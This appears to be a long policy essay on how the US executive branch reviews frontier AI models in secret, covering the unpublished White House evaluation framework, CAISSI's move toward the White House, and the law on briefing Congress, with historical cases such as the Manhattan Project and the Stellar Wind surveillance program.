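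On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release in early July.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these two cases turned a voluntary program into compulsory licensing. He reasons that companies that had watched Anthropic lose its newest product would not refuse a request. The order's no-licensing clause is probably still legally intact, since Commerce used a separate power against Anthropic and only asked OpenAI to wait. But Conner is probably right about the effect. OpenAI complied even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, made clear that he would have preferred an open launch, so nobody can tell what would have happened if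 it had refused. Conner, whose think tank criticizes the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it.

### The framework nobody published

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. An official confirmed this to reporters on August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House would not disclose the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not.

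The White House showed its AI model evaluation framework to the companies it would affect most. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the text with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as some smaller ones, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Uninvited companies, the press and outside researchers were not shown the text. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, so some members of Congress evidently lacked it too.

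People briefed on the August 4 meetings described the framework's text to reporters for Axios' *Scoop*. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose developer does not release the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models.

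If the leaked account is right, the missing definitions would limit what the public could learn from the framework's release. People would see how a review proceeds but not how officials decide that a model needs one, because that decision would still depend on a classified threshold and the NSA director's judgment.

The administration seems to have given no public reason for withholding an unclassified document. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside experts, or something else. A White House official told CNN only that work with industry to put the framework into practice was continuing. Some defenders in Washington said the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. That is a fair argument against detailed regulations, but an agency can publish a policy and revise it a month later.

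A better argument for caution is that parts of the text could help foreign spies. A list of trusted partners would show them which organizations hold unreleased models, and a description of the storage arrangements might help them break in. Officials could black out those passages and release the rest. It is harder to see what an adversary would gain from the general definition of a covered model or the order of steps in a review. By August 4 the administration had already shown the text to staff at many companies, and the main points reached reporters almost at once.

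Critics have mostly objected to the unpublished framework, though Hickok also wanted the order to set a public standard for evaluating AI systems. Chris McGuire, who works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Conner worried that secret rules would allow favoritism. He wrote that an administration could give its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's. No evidence suggests that this has happened, but his point is that outsiders couldn't find out if the partner list was hidden.

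In September, more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to release the text of its AI framework (Ashley Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Semafor, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signers ranged from Public Citizen and Free Press on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. Despite their differences over how much to regulate AI, they all wanted the government to disclose the terms on which it reviews models. They also warned that secrecy could entrench the largest laboratories, which know the rules while smaller competitors don't, and asked the administration to involve Congress.

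The White House had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News. It was still unreleased on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. By then, a lawsuit was seeking the text (Protect Democracy, *Complaint*, 2026).

Because the framework is unclassified, the safeguards on classification don't apply to it. No official had to identify the damage its release would cause, and it has no date on which the secrecy should end.

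### CAISSI moves toward the White House

CAISSI also lost much of its independence from the White House. In April, before the order, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Besides stopping CAISSI's public reports, the White House told it to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies, according to CNN. Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA instead. Others objected that only CAISSI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would complicate the work.

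In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. The same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

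The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. CAISSI still had no permanent leader and wasn't publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

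Some critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money. The second view has some merit, because CAISSI had little influence when it was further away. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the office appeared to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and that its evaluations seemed to have little effect on the decision.

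The move may well get CAISSI's results to decision-makers, but it doesn't help outsiders check them. If the reports of the move are accurate, the testers now answer to Cairncross, one of the officials who stopped them from publishing. An informal arrangement also leaves few documents for a congressional committee to examine. Nothing made public suggests that CAISSI has found a serious danger that officials are hiding, but without its published reports, outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

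Outsiders can still learn about these models from other testers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing the tests on each new model, and Transformer noted that those for GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISSI. In a government project, the White House would control the developer as well as the government's testers, so the same officials would decide whether a British institute could run its tests and whether anyone could publish the results.

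## What would legislators be told?

In August 2026, senators who wanted to read the White House's AI framework had to request it in writing, because no law required the administration to share it. Congress has much stronger rights to information about classified programs that the government runs itself. How much its members would learn about a secret AI project would depend mainly on which agency ran it and which legal category officials put it in.

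Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office and don't need security clearances, although their staff do. The executive branch still requires members to have a need to know, which in practice usually means sitting on the relevant committee.

### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. Before then, Congress took little interest in overseeing intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018). Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are planning, but the agencies do not need the committees' approval to go ahead. The president must also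 report illegal activities promptly.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agencies to give the committees any material they request for their work, including the legal basis for an agency's activities. The duty applies only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An agency could rely on that phrase to withhold details of an AI model. But the general provisions give officials no authority to withhold information from the committees on the grounds that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure. In practice, agencies and the committees negotiate over what is shared.

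Agencies also decide for themselves which activities are significant enough to report. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes the internal directive that generally gives an agency 14 days to notify the committees after it decides an activity is significant. The directive's examples include new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. If the NSA trained a model to break into foreign networks, it would almost certainly have to report that. It is less clear whether the NSA would have to report a general-purpose model that nobody had yet put to use, and the agency itself would decide.

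### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each one in a written "finding" and normally send it to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* allows the president to tell only the Gang of Eight, meaning the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee.

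The law on covert action doesn't cover building an AI model, so it wouldn't put a secret AI project under the Gang of Eight's oversight, as people often assume. It could cover using a model. Harris and Harris want the project to turn each new capability against rivals, and if the CIA used a model to sabotage a Chinese data center while hiding the American role, the president would need a finding. If the military did something similar, it might call the operation a traditional military activity, which the law exempts. The Congressional Research Service notes that members of Congress have complained that the military overuses one such label, "operational preparation of the environment", and so avoids the intelligence committees.

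Congress tightened the rules in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for restricting access to a finding, and must tell every member of the intelligence committees that the finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all the members or give the eight leaders new reasons for keeping it restricted. The president can renew the restriction this way indefinitely.

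A president may also give no advance notice, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion". Congress said in 1991 that this meant within a few days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to meet that deadline but claimed a constitutional right to take longer.

For sensitive intelligence work that isn't covert action, officials sometimes brief only the four leaders of the intelligence committees. No statute or committee rule provides for these "Gang of Four" briefings, but the committees have reportedly accepted them. So if an intelligence agency ran the AI project, officials could brief only four legislators on its most sensitive parts instead of eight, with no 180-day review.

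### Five sets of rules for the most secret programs

Officials would probably put the most sensitive parts of an AI project into special access programs, or into controlled access programs, the intelligence agencies' equivalent. Congress has written separate notification rules for different parts of the government.

| Who runs the AI project | Whom officials must tell | What must happen before it starts | How far officials can narrow this |
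|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Intelligence and appropriations committees, plus the four party leaders | Notice; no spending until then | No general waiver |
| Pentagon | Armed services and appropriations committees | Notice, then a 30-day wait | The secretary can limit the contents of reports to committee leaders |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's weapons agency | Armed services and appropriations committees | Notice, then a 30-day wait | As at the Pentagon, and the agency can also waive the wait |
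| Rest of the Energy Department | Party leaders, the committees that handle the department, and each chamber's main government oversight committee | Notice, then a 30-day wait | Officials can leave details out of a report but must still give them to the same people |
| White House office | The four party leaders only | Notice, a 30-day wait and a briefing | No waiver, but nobody else has to hear |

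On paper, the intelligence agencies have the strictest rules. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires an agency to notify Congress before creating a program or any new compartment inside one. The agency must also list its compartments every year, and Congress gets briefings at least twice a year. Since December 2024, an agency has also had to give notice before moving a capability out of one of these programs, with exceptions for urgent counterintelligence threats and reorganizations. Congress seems to have wanted to stop officials from hiding a program by renaming it.

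The defense secretary used to have to send the committees a yearly report describing each special access program, its milestones, and its past and expected costs, but a note in the U.S. Code records that this duty ended on December 31, 2021. The duty to give notice and wait 30 days before starting a program has no such end date.

The secretary can also "waive" a program, which means giving the information only to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long studied government secrecy, counts eight such members. The Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017) also gives access to the committees' staff directors, who could help those members. On a plain reading, a waiver reduces what goes into the reports but doesn't cancel the notice before a program starts. In 2021 Congress also barred the defense secretary from taking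 any action that limits the defense committees' access to classified programs in their jurisdiction (the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*). It's hard to reconcile that ban with waivers, but Congress left the waivers in place.

A Pentagon AI project might also avoid the waiting period by joining an existing program. The department groups its special access programs under broad "umbrellas", and the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2024) applies the 30-day wait to new umbrellas. It describes these as rare and directs staff to fit new capabilities into existing programs where possible. The defense committees should hear about changes to what a program protects, but officials would not have to wait for their reaction. Officials might therefore report a model that could disable an enemy's air defenses as an update to an older cyber program.

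The Energy Department's Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories belong to the NNSA, whose waiver powers are wider than the Pentagon's because the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* also lets it skip the 30-day wait. Oak Ridge and Argonne are outside the NNSA, and the U.S. Code gives a much wider group of members a claim to hear about secret programs there. Both kinds of laboratory have supercomputers, so officials could place an AI project at one or the other to choose who oversees it.

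Congress passed the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* in 2022 to cover programs that the other rules miss, including any sensitive program set up "at the direction of the President". Before then, a president could have argued that none of the rules applied to a secret program inside the White House. The law closes that gap but requires telling only the four party leaders, who are among the busiest people in Congress and may know little about AI. If the White House office to which CAISSI's staff reportedly answer ran a special access program, Congress would probably learn of it through this law.

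These rules apply only to programs with special restrictions. If the Pentagon marked its AI work Secret without adding such restrictions, the committees would learn about it through ordinary hearings and budget requests, and might well learn more that way.

### What a briefed member can do with a secret

In 2006, Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to President George W. Bush about warrantless surveillance. She complained that members who attended Gang of Eight briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. The Congressional Research Service found that the executive branch, not the statute, appears to have imposed such restrictions. Congress could therefore write better rules. The House intelligence committee tried to take control of the briefings in 2009, but the House gave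 way after the Obama administration threatened a veto.

These restrictions would hinder oversight more in an AI project than in most covert operations. A senator can judge for himself whether it is wise to arm a rebel group, but he would need expert help to interpret a model's safety tests. The officials who run the program would decide whether his adviser got access.

Members would also struggle to hear from the engineers. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) bars contractors from giving special access material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the Pentagon office that runs the special access system. Most of the people who can build a frontier model work for companies, so this rule could silence the best witnesses. The rule for intelligence work is looser, because Congress requires contractors' secrecy agreements to allow disclosures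 to Congress.

Legislators can speak publicly about classified matters, but doing so is risky. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the courts could not punish him for it, though his colleagues could have. A member who did the same today would probably lose access to classified information. Both chambers also have procedures for voting to publish classified information over a president's objection, but neither appears ever to have completed one.

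Defenders of limited briefings point out that leaders can take their concerns straight to the president. Representative Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House intelligence committee, denied that a briefed member is helpless and said he had once got a policy changed by complaining to President Bush. That may work for a leader of the president's own party with a specific complaint, but the president still decides the outcome, and voters never learn that there was a dispute.

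### Money and auditors

Congress can stop a program by refusing to fund it. Agencies may generally spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress specifically authorized it, and may never spend money on one for which Congress denied funds. The committees set the secret amounts in classified annexes to the public bills. Other members can usually read the annexes in a secure room, but few have time, so most vote on totals without knowing what they pay for.

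The CIA also has a contingency reserve, which it can use to start a covert action without asking Congress first. The Gang of Eight could urge the committees not to refill the reserve, though they would have to tell the committees why. The reserve might pay for an operation that uses a model, but it almost certainly couldn't pay for data centers.

The Pentagon's AI infrastructure request would weaken this control in a different way. The money would come through reconciliation, so Congress could approve several years of spending in one vote, outside the annual bills in which appropriators normally set conditions and cut programs that are going badly.

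Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO (2001) said it had broad authority to evaluate agency programs and a legal right to agency records. Intelligence agencies have never fully accepted this. A GAO official testified the same year that the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s, because the agency wasn't providing enough access (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists).

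In 2010 Congress told the director of national intelligence to write a policy on GAO's access to intelligence information. ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) directs agencies to cooperate and forbids blanket refusals. But agencies generally may not give GAO information about core work that the intelligence committees oversee, including collection, analytical techniques and intelligence funding. Information about an NSA model that analyzed intercepted messages would clearly fall under this exception.

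In *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, McClanahan (2024), a lawyer who runs a public interest firm specializing in national security, quoted an internal CIA regulation on what to do when an intelligence committee itself asks GAO to investigate. Staff are to keep most intelligence material out of the reply to GAO and send it directly to the committee. The committee then gets the documents without GAO's analysis of them, even though more GAO employees hold top-level clearances than the two intelligence committees have staff.

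McClanahan goes too far in concluding that GAO can investigate "basically nothing" in the intelligence agencies, since his own footnotes mention audits of facilities and contract management. GAO also routinely audits Pentagon weapons programs. It would thus be better able to audit the AI project if the Pentagon owned it than if an intelligence agency did, though few GAO auditors have the training to evaluate a frontier model.

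Committees without a recognized role would learn even less. In April 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales repeatedly told the House Judiciary Committee that the answers to its questions were classified, and said that intelligence matters belonged to the intelligence committees. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the chairman, James Sensenbrenner, a Republican like the president, as complaining that his committee had been "put in the trash heap". A secret AI project could affect civil rights, employment and elections, and the committees responsible for those subjects might get the same reply.

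### The Manhattan Project: seven members of Congress

Congress had almost none of these rules during the Second World War. The Army at first paid for the atomic bomb from the president's emergency money and from broad military appropriations with uninformative titles. By early 1944 the project cost too much to fund this way. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders about the bomb, and in June officials told four senators. These seven of the 531 members of Congress helped get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

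Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, led a committee investigating waste in war production. In June 1943 his staff began asking about a huge plant being built near Pasco, Washington, to make plutonium. Stimson phoned him and said it was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed at once to drop the inquiry. He seems to have picked up a rumor about a powerful new weapon soon afterwards, but when complaints about waste at the site led him to ask again in 1944, Stimson refused. Truman got a full briefing on April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been passing atomic secrets to Soviet intelligence for more than three years.

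Stimson had a respectable case for secrecy. The country was at war, he feared that Germany was building a bomb too, and a public argument about the plant could have told the enemy where to look. The project's success does not show that Congress was unnecessary, because nobody in Congress could ask whether the country should still build the bomb once Germany was close to defeat, or how the president should use it. The members who knew about the project had been told about the weapon and its cost, and had agreed to help fund it.

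A president could not legally finance an AI project that way now. Officials would have to notify members of Congress before starting, and Pentagon officials would then have to wait 30 days. But officials must tell only eight members the details of a waived program, about as many as the seven who were told in 1944. The eight would have a legal right to learn much more than the seven did, but they would have the same difficulty asking colleagues to vote against something they couldn't describe.

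### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy: access without distance

After the war Congress gave itself far more oversight of the bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bomb under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later applied to the intelligence agencies. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. It had its own cleared staff and, over time, gained power over the commission's budget. No committee since has had such strong formal powers over a secret technology.

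The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used its powers mostly to push the nuclear program forward. In 1949 many of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman hard for it. Later members championed nuclear submarines and commercial reactors. By the 1970s critics regarded the committee as a partner of the industry it was supposed to oversee, and complained that it neglected reactor safety. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, partly because the same agency was promoting and regulating nuclear power, and abolished the committee in 1977.

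The committee did some real oversight. Its 1957 hearings on radioactive fallout gave the public information that the commission had been slow to provide. But the government ran secret or poorly disclosed radiation experiments on people for decades while the committee existed, and the committee did not stop them. In 1986 a House subcommittee without the old committee's special position published a damning report on those experiments.

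A committee devoted to AI could easily develop in the same way. Members would volunteer because they cared about beating China or because a data center was going up in their state. They would spend years with the project's leaders, share their secrets, and hear very little from anyone who thought the project was a mistake. Strong access laws would let members learn what the project was doing but would not make them want to stop it.

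### The Senate's study of CIA interrogation: five years to find out

The CIA began holding and harshly interrogating suspected terrorists in 2002. For four years it briefed only the leaders of the intelligence committees. The full committees heard about the program on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush announced it on television.

In March 2009 the Senate intelligence committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's interrogation program. A small team led by Daniel Jones, a former FBI analyst, went through more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails and other records. The committee approved a report in December 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The full study, more than 6,700 pages long, is still classified. The staff concluded that the interrogations were much more brutal than the CIA had admitted, that they were not an effective way to get intelligence,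 and that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department.

Briefings could not have produced those findings, because the briefings were among the problems the staff found. They succeeded because they could compare what officials told Congress with what interrogators had written at the time. In an AI project, the equivalent would be access to the original test logs and training records, and ideally to the model itself, instead of slides summarizing them.

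The CIA made the work very difficult. It required the Senate staff to read the documents in a building it controlled, on computers it had set up, and paid contractors to review each document first. In 2010 it removed hundreds of documents from the system that the staff had already received. In early 2014 CIA employees searched computers that the staff were using, because they suspected the staff had obtained an internal CIA review of the program. A CIA lawyer also asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the staff. CIA director John Brennan at first denied that the agency had hacked the Senate. The CIA's inspector general then found that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department did not prosecute anyone.

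The study has weaknesses. Republicans on the committee withdrew early, and the staff did not interview the CIA officers involved, partly because a criminal investigation was under way. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but rejected the conclusion that the interrogations had produced no unique intelligence. Even so, nobody has seriously disputed most of the documents the staff quoted.

The slow pace would be a bigger problem for AI. The inquiry took more than five and a half years from the vote to the published summary, and the interrogations it examined had already ended. A similar inquiry that finished today would have started in early 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. By the time the staff had read everything, the project would have replaced its model several times.

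### Would legislators leak?

The main argument for telling so few people is that members of Congress may reveal secrets, and some have. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, who sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said on television that American scientists were trying to build a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli, a member of the House intelligence committee, revealed that the CIA had paid a Guatemalan colonel linked to the killing of an American. In 2018 the Senate intelligence committee's former security director, James Wolfe, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him with leaking secrets.

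The largest known leaks have come from outside Congress. Chelsea Manning was an Army analyst, Edward Snowden an NSA contractor, and Jack Teixeira an airman who posted military secrets to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Officials who blame Congress for leaks are not always reliable. In 1987 Oliver North, a former White House aide, justified deceiving Congress about secret arms sales to Iran partly by accusing members of leaking details of an operation against hijackers. *Newsweek* then revealed that North had been a source for its story about the operation.

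These examples don't show that members are more discreet than officials. Far more people in the executive branch know secrets, so one would expect more leaks from there, and investigators rarely identify the leaker. Prosecutors also have good reason to avoid cases against members. Still, adding a few dozen legislators and cleared staff to a project with thousands of employees and contractors would probably raise the risk only slightly. Spying is the stronger worry, because members don't go through the background checks that their staff do and would be valuable recruits for a foreign intelligence service.

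The damage from a leak would also depend on what officials had told legislators. A careless senator could reveal that the project existed, that a model had failed a test, or that it could break into a certain kind of network. The last disclosure could be harmful, and officials might reasonably share such details only with cleared staff and a few members. But a senator couldn't leak the model weights or the training recipe, because nobody in Congress would have a copy of either.

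## How did the warrantless surveillance program after 9/11 escape its overseers?

In October 2001 four members of Congress learned that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without court orders. No one has shown that any of them leaked it. The President's Surveillance Program, code-named Stellar Wind, stayed secret until December 2005. For much of that time the White House also kept it from most of the Justice Department and the surveillance court, and kept the legal reasoning behind it from the NSA's lawyers.

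In 2008, Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to reconstruct what had happened. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) drew on about 200 interviews, though several central figures refused to talk or did not reply. The most detailed volume was *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009), by that department's Office of the Inspector General. The government released a redacted version of the full report only in April 2015, after The New York Times sued for it, according to NWAonline's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*.

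The law at issue, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), generally requires the government to get an order from a special court that meets in secret before intercepting communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Congress passed it after investigators found that presidents of both parties had spied on Americans for political ends.

### A presidential order and a single lawyer

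Soon after the attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether the NSA could do more. Its director, Michael Hayden, said it could not under existing law, then listed what would help if he had more authority. A working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) set out the agency's case. The NSA waited four to six weeks on average between requesting a court order and receiving data, and a day or more even in emergencies, while terrorists could change phones or email accounts much faster. The 1978 law also required an order to collect a foreigner's email from a company in the United States, even if the foreigner had never been there.

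Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted an order that President George W. Bush signed on October 4, 2001. The order let the NSA collect calls and emails without a warrant if it had probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism. It also let the agency collect metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, on a much larger scale. Hayden was the only NSA official who helped develop the order, and he recalled no Justice Department lawyers at the discussions he attended. They might well have objected, since in December 1999 the department had told the NSA that a more cautious plan, which would have hidden Americans' phone numbers from analysts, broke the 1978 law.

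Attorney General John Ashcroft learned of the program on the day he certified that it was lawful. Four weeks later, John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, wrote the first legal opinion that dealt with the program directly. Yoo argued that Congress could not restrict the president's constitutional power to gather intelligence against an attacker, so officials should read the 1978 law as not trying to. He considered the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches the only real limit, and he thought it was reasonable to search for terrorists planning another attack.

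Yoo's successors found serious gaps in his legal opinions. He never mentioned a section of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that allows wiretapping without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out the leading Supreme Court case on presidential power, which struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. And he described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions did not cover what the agency was doing.

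A second lawyer would probably have noticed the problems in Yoo's opinion. The Office of Legal Counsel normally has colleagues review every opinion, but Bush personally decided which officials outside the operation could know about the program, and he did not include Jay Bybee, who ran the office and supervised Yoo. Addington refused to show the opinion to the NSA's general counsel, Robert Deitz, and read him only a paragraph or two over a secure phone line. According to EFF, a digital rights group, neither Deitz nor the NSA's inspector general had seen the full text two years into the program.

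Deitz had already told Hayden, the day after Bush signed the order, that it was lawful. Emptywheel's *The Magic Lawyering Behind Stellar Wind* quotes a passage in which he predicted that the Supreme Court would agree, though not unanimously. Hayden took further assurance from Ashcroft's signature, and Ashcroft relied on Yoo. Several officials had approved the program, but only Yoo had written a legal argument for it, and almost nobody could read it. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified records, was still suing for Yoo's opinions nearly eight years later, according to its *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

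Bush had to renew the order about every 45 days, but nobody outside the executive branch had to agree. Before each renewal, intelligence analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing what it was for. If the draft did not make a compelling case, CIA lawyers asked for more material. Staff called these papers the "scary memos", and no intelligence chief ever declined to sign one. For a while around the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the NSA also widened the program's targets to include Iraq's intelligence service.

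### One judge and a few legislators

The surveillance court found out about Stellar Wind because of James Baker, who ran the Justice Department office that prepared applications to the court and had not been told about the program. The Blaze's *Classified Report Reveals How a Government Lawyer Discovered a Secret NSA Surveillance* (2015) describes how he spotted "strange, unattributed" wording in an ordinary application. The information came from Stellar Wind, and the department was about to use it to ask a judge for a warrant.

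Baker wanted to tell the court, but Ashcroft ordered him in writing not to while the department considered the question. When a second such application arrived in January 2002, Baker refused to sign it, because lawyers who appear before a judge without an opponent have a special duty to be candid. Another official, Daniel Levin, signed it instead and took it to a judge's home, where he said only that the case involved a special classified program. The judge approved it without asking questions. Addington later said Baker should be fired.

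The White House then agreed to tell one judge, Royce Lamberth, who presided over the court. Ashcroft made clear that he was informing Lamberth, not asking for approval. Lamberth said he was comfortable with the program. His successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, was the only judge who knew about it from May 2002 until January 2006. Baker arranged for applications that drew on Stellar Wind to go only to the presiding judge, but he could not tell his own staff why. Some were uneasy enough that his deputy had to reassign their cases.

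The White House first told Congress about the program on October 25, 2001, when it briefed the four leaders of the intelligence committees. The NSA counted 49 briefings for members and staff by January 2007, 17 of them before the press exposed the program. Hayden said nobody at the many briefings he gave ever suggested stopping it. The first $25 million came from the director of central intelligence, so the NSA could start work within days without waiting for a new appropriation.

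The silence of members of Congress is weak evidence that they consented, because they could not get advice. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or lawyers. He put a copy of the letter in a safe. He had seen a description of the program, but he had no obvious way to act without revealing it.

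### The hospital bed

Yoo left the department in May 2003. His replacement as adviser on the program, Patrick Philbin, read the opinions, visited the NSA three times to learn how the program worked, and decided he had to redo the legal analysis from scratch. That autumn he persuaded Addington to let Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, into the program. Addington briefed Goldsmith in about five minutes, and Goldsmith remarked afterwards that the program didn't seem so bad. He changed his mind after studying it for three weeks, which most members of Congress who heard about the program never had the chance to do.

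By early March 2004 Philbin, Goldsmith and the deputy attorney general, James Comey, had concluded that some of the activities had no legal basis. Ashcroft agreed, but that same day he went into the hospital with severe pancreatitis, leaving Comey in charge. The current order was due to expire on March 11. Comey refused to certify the next one, although he said Cheney warned him that refusing would put thousands of lives at risk.

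On March 10 the White House called in the Gang of Eight without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, said the legislators' consensus was that the program should continue. Three of the eight, including Rockefeller and Representative Nancy Pelosi, later denied there had been a consensus. The dispute remains unsettled because the meeting was secret and the inspector general did not interview the legislators.

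That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, took the new order to Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. Ashcroft told Gonzales and Card that he shared the legal concerns and that Comey was acting attorney general. The next morning Bush renewed the program with Gonzales's certification instead of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted letters of resignation, and several other officials considered leaving. When Comey spoke to Bush on March 12, he got the impression that the staff had not fully told the president of the objections. Within a week Bush agreed to change the program.

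Justice Department lawyers corrected the program when Congress and the surveillance court had not tried to, and its defenders are right to credit the executive branch for that. But the correction took nearly two and a half years and depended on senior officials being willing to resign together. It also changed the program's legal basis more than the surveillance itself. emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013) quotes the NSA inspector general's account that Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, the NSA stopped on March 26, and officials immediately began seeking to regain the authority through the surveillance court. Kollar-Kotelly signed an order allowing the collection that July.

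### From exposure to a law

The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping on December 16, 2005. The newspaper had held the story for more than a year after officials argued that publication would help terrorists. One of its sources, Thomas Tamm, was a lawyer in Baker's office. He later said he had become suspicious because some applications went only to the chief judge, a precaution that helped hide the program, and his own colleagues would not explain why.

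Bush quickly confirmed the interception of messages involving suspected members of al-Qaeda, which he called the Terrorist Surveillance Program, but said nothing about the bulk collection of metadata. When senators later asked Gonzales, by then attorney general, about the 2004 dispute, he told them that it had concerned other intelligence activities, although the same presidential order had covered both those activities and the interception. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that he had not meant to mislead Congress but had misled anyone who didn't already know the facts.

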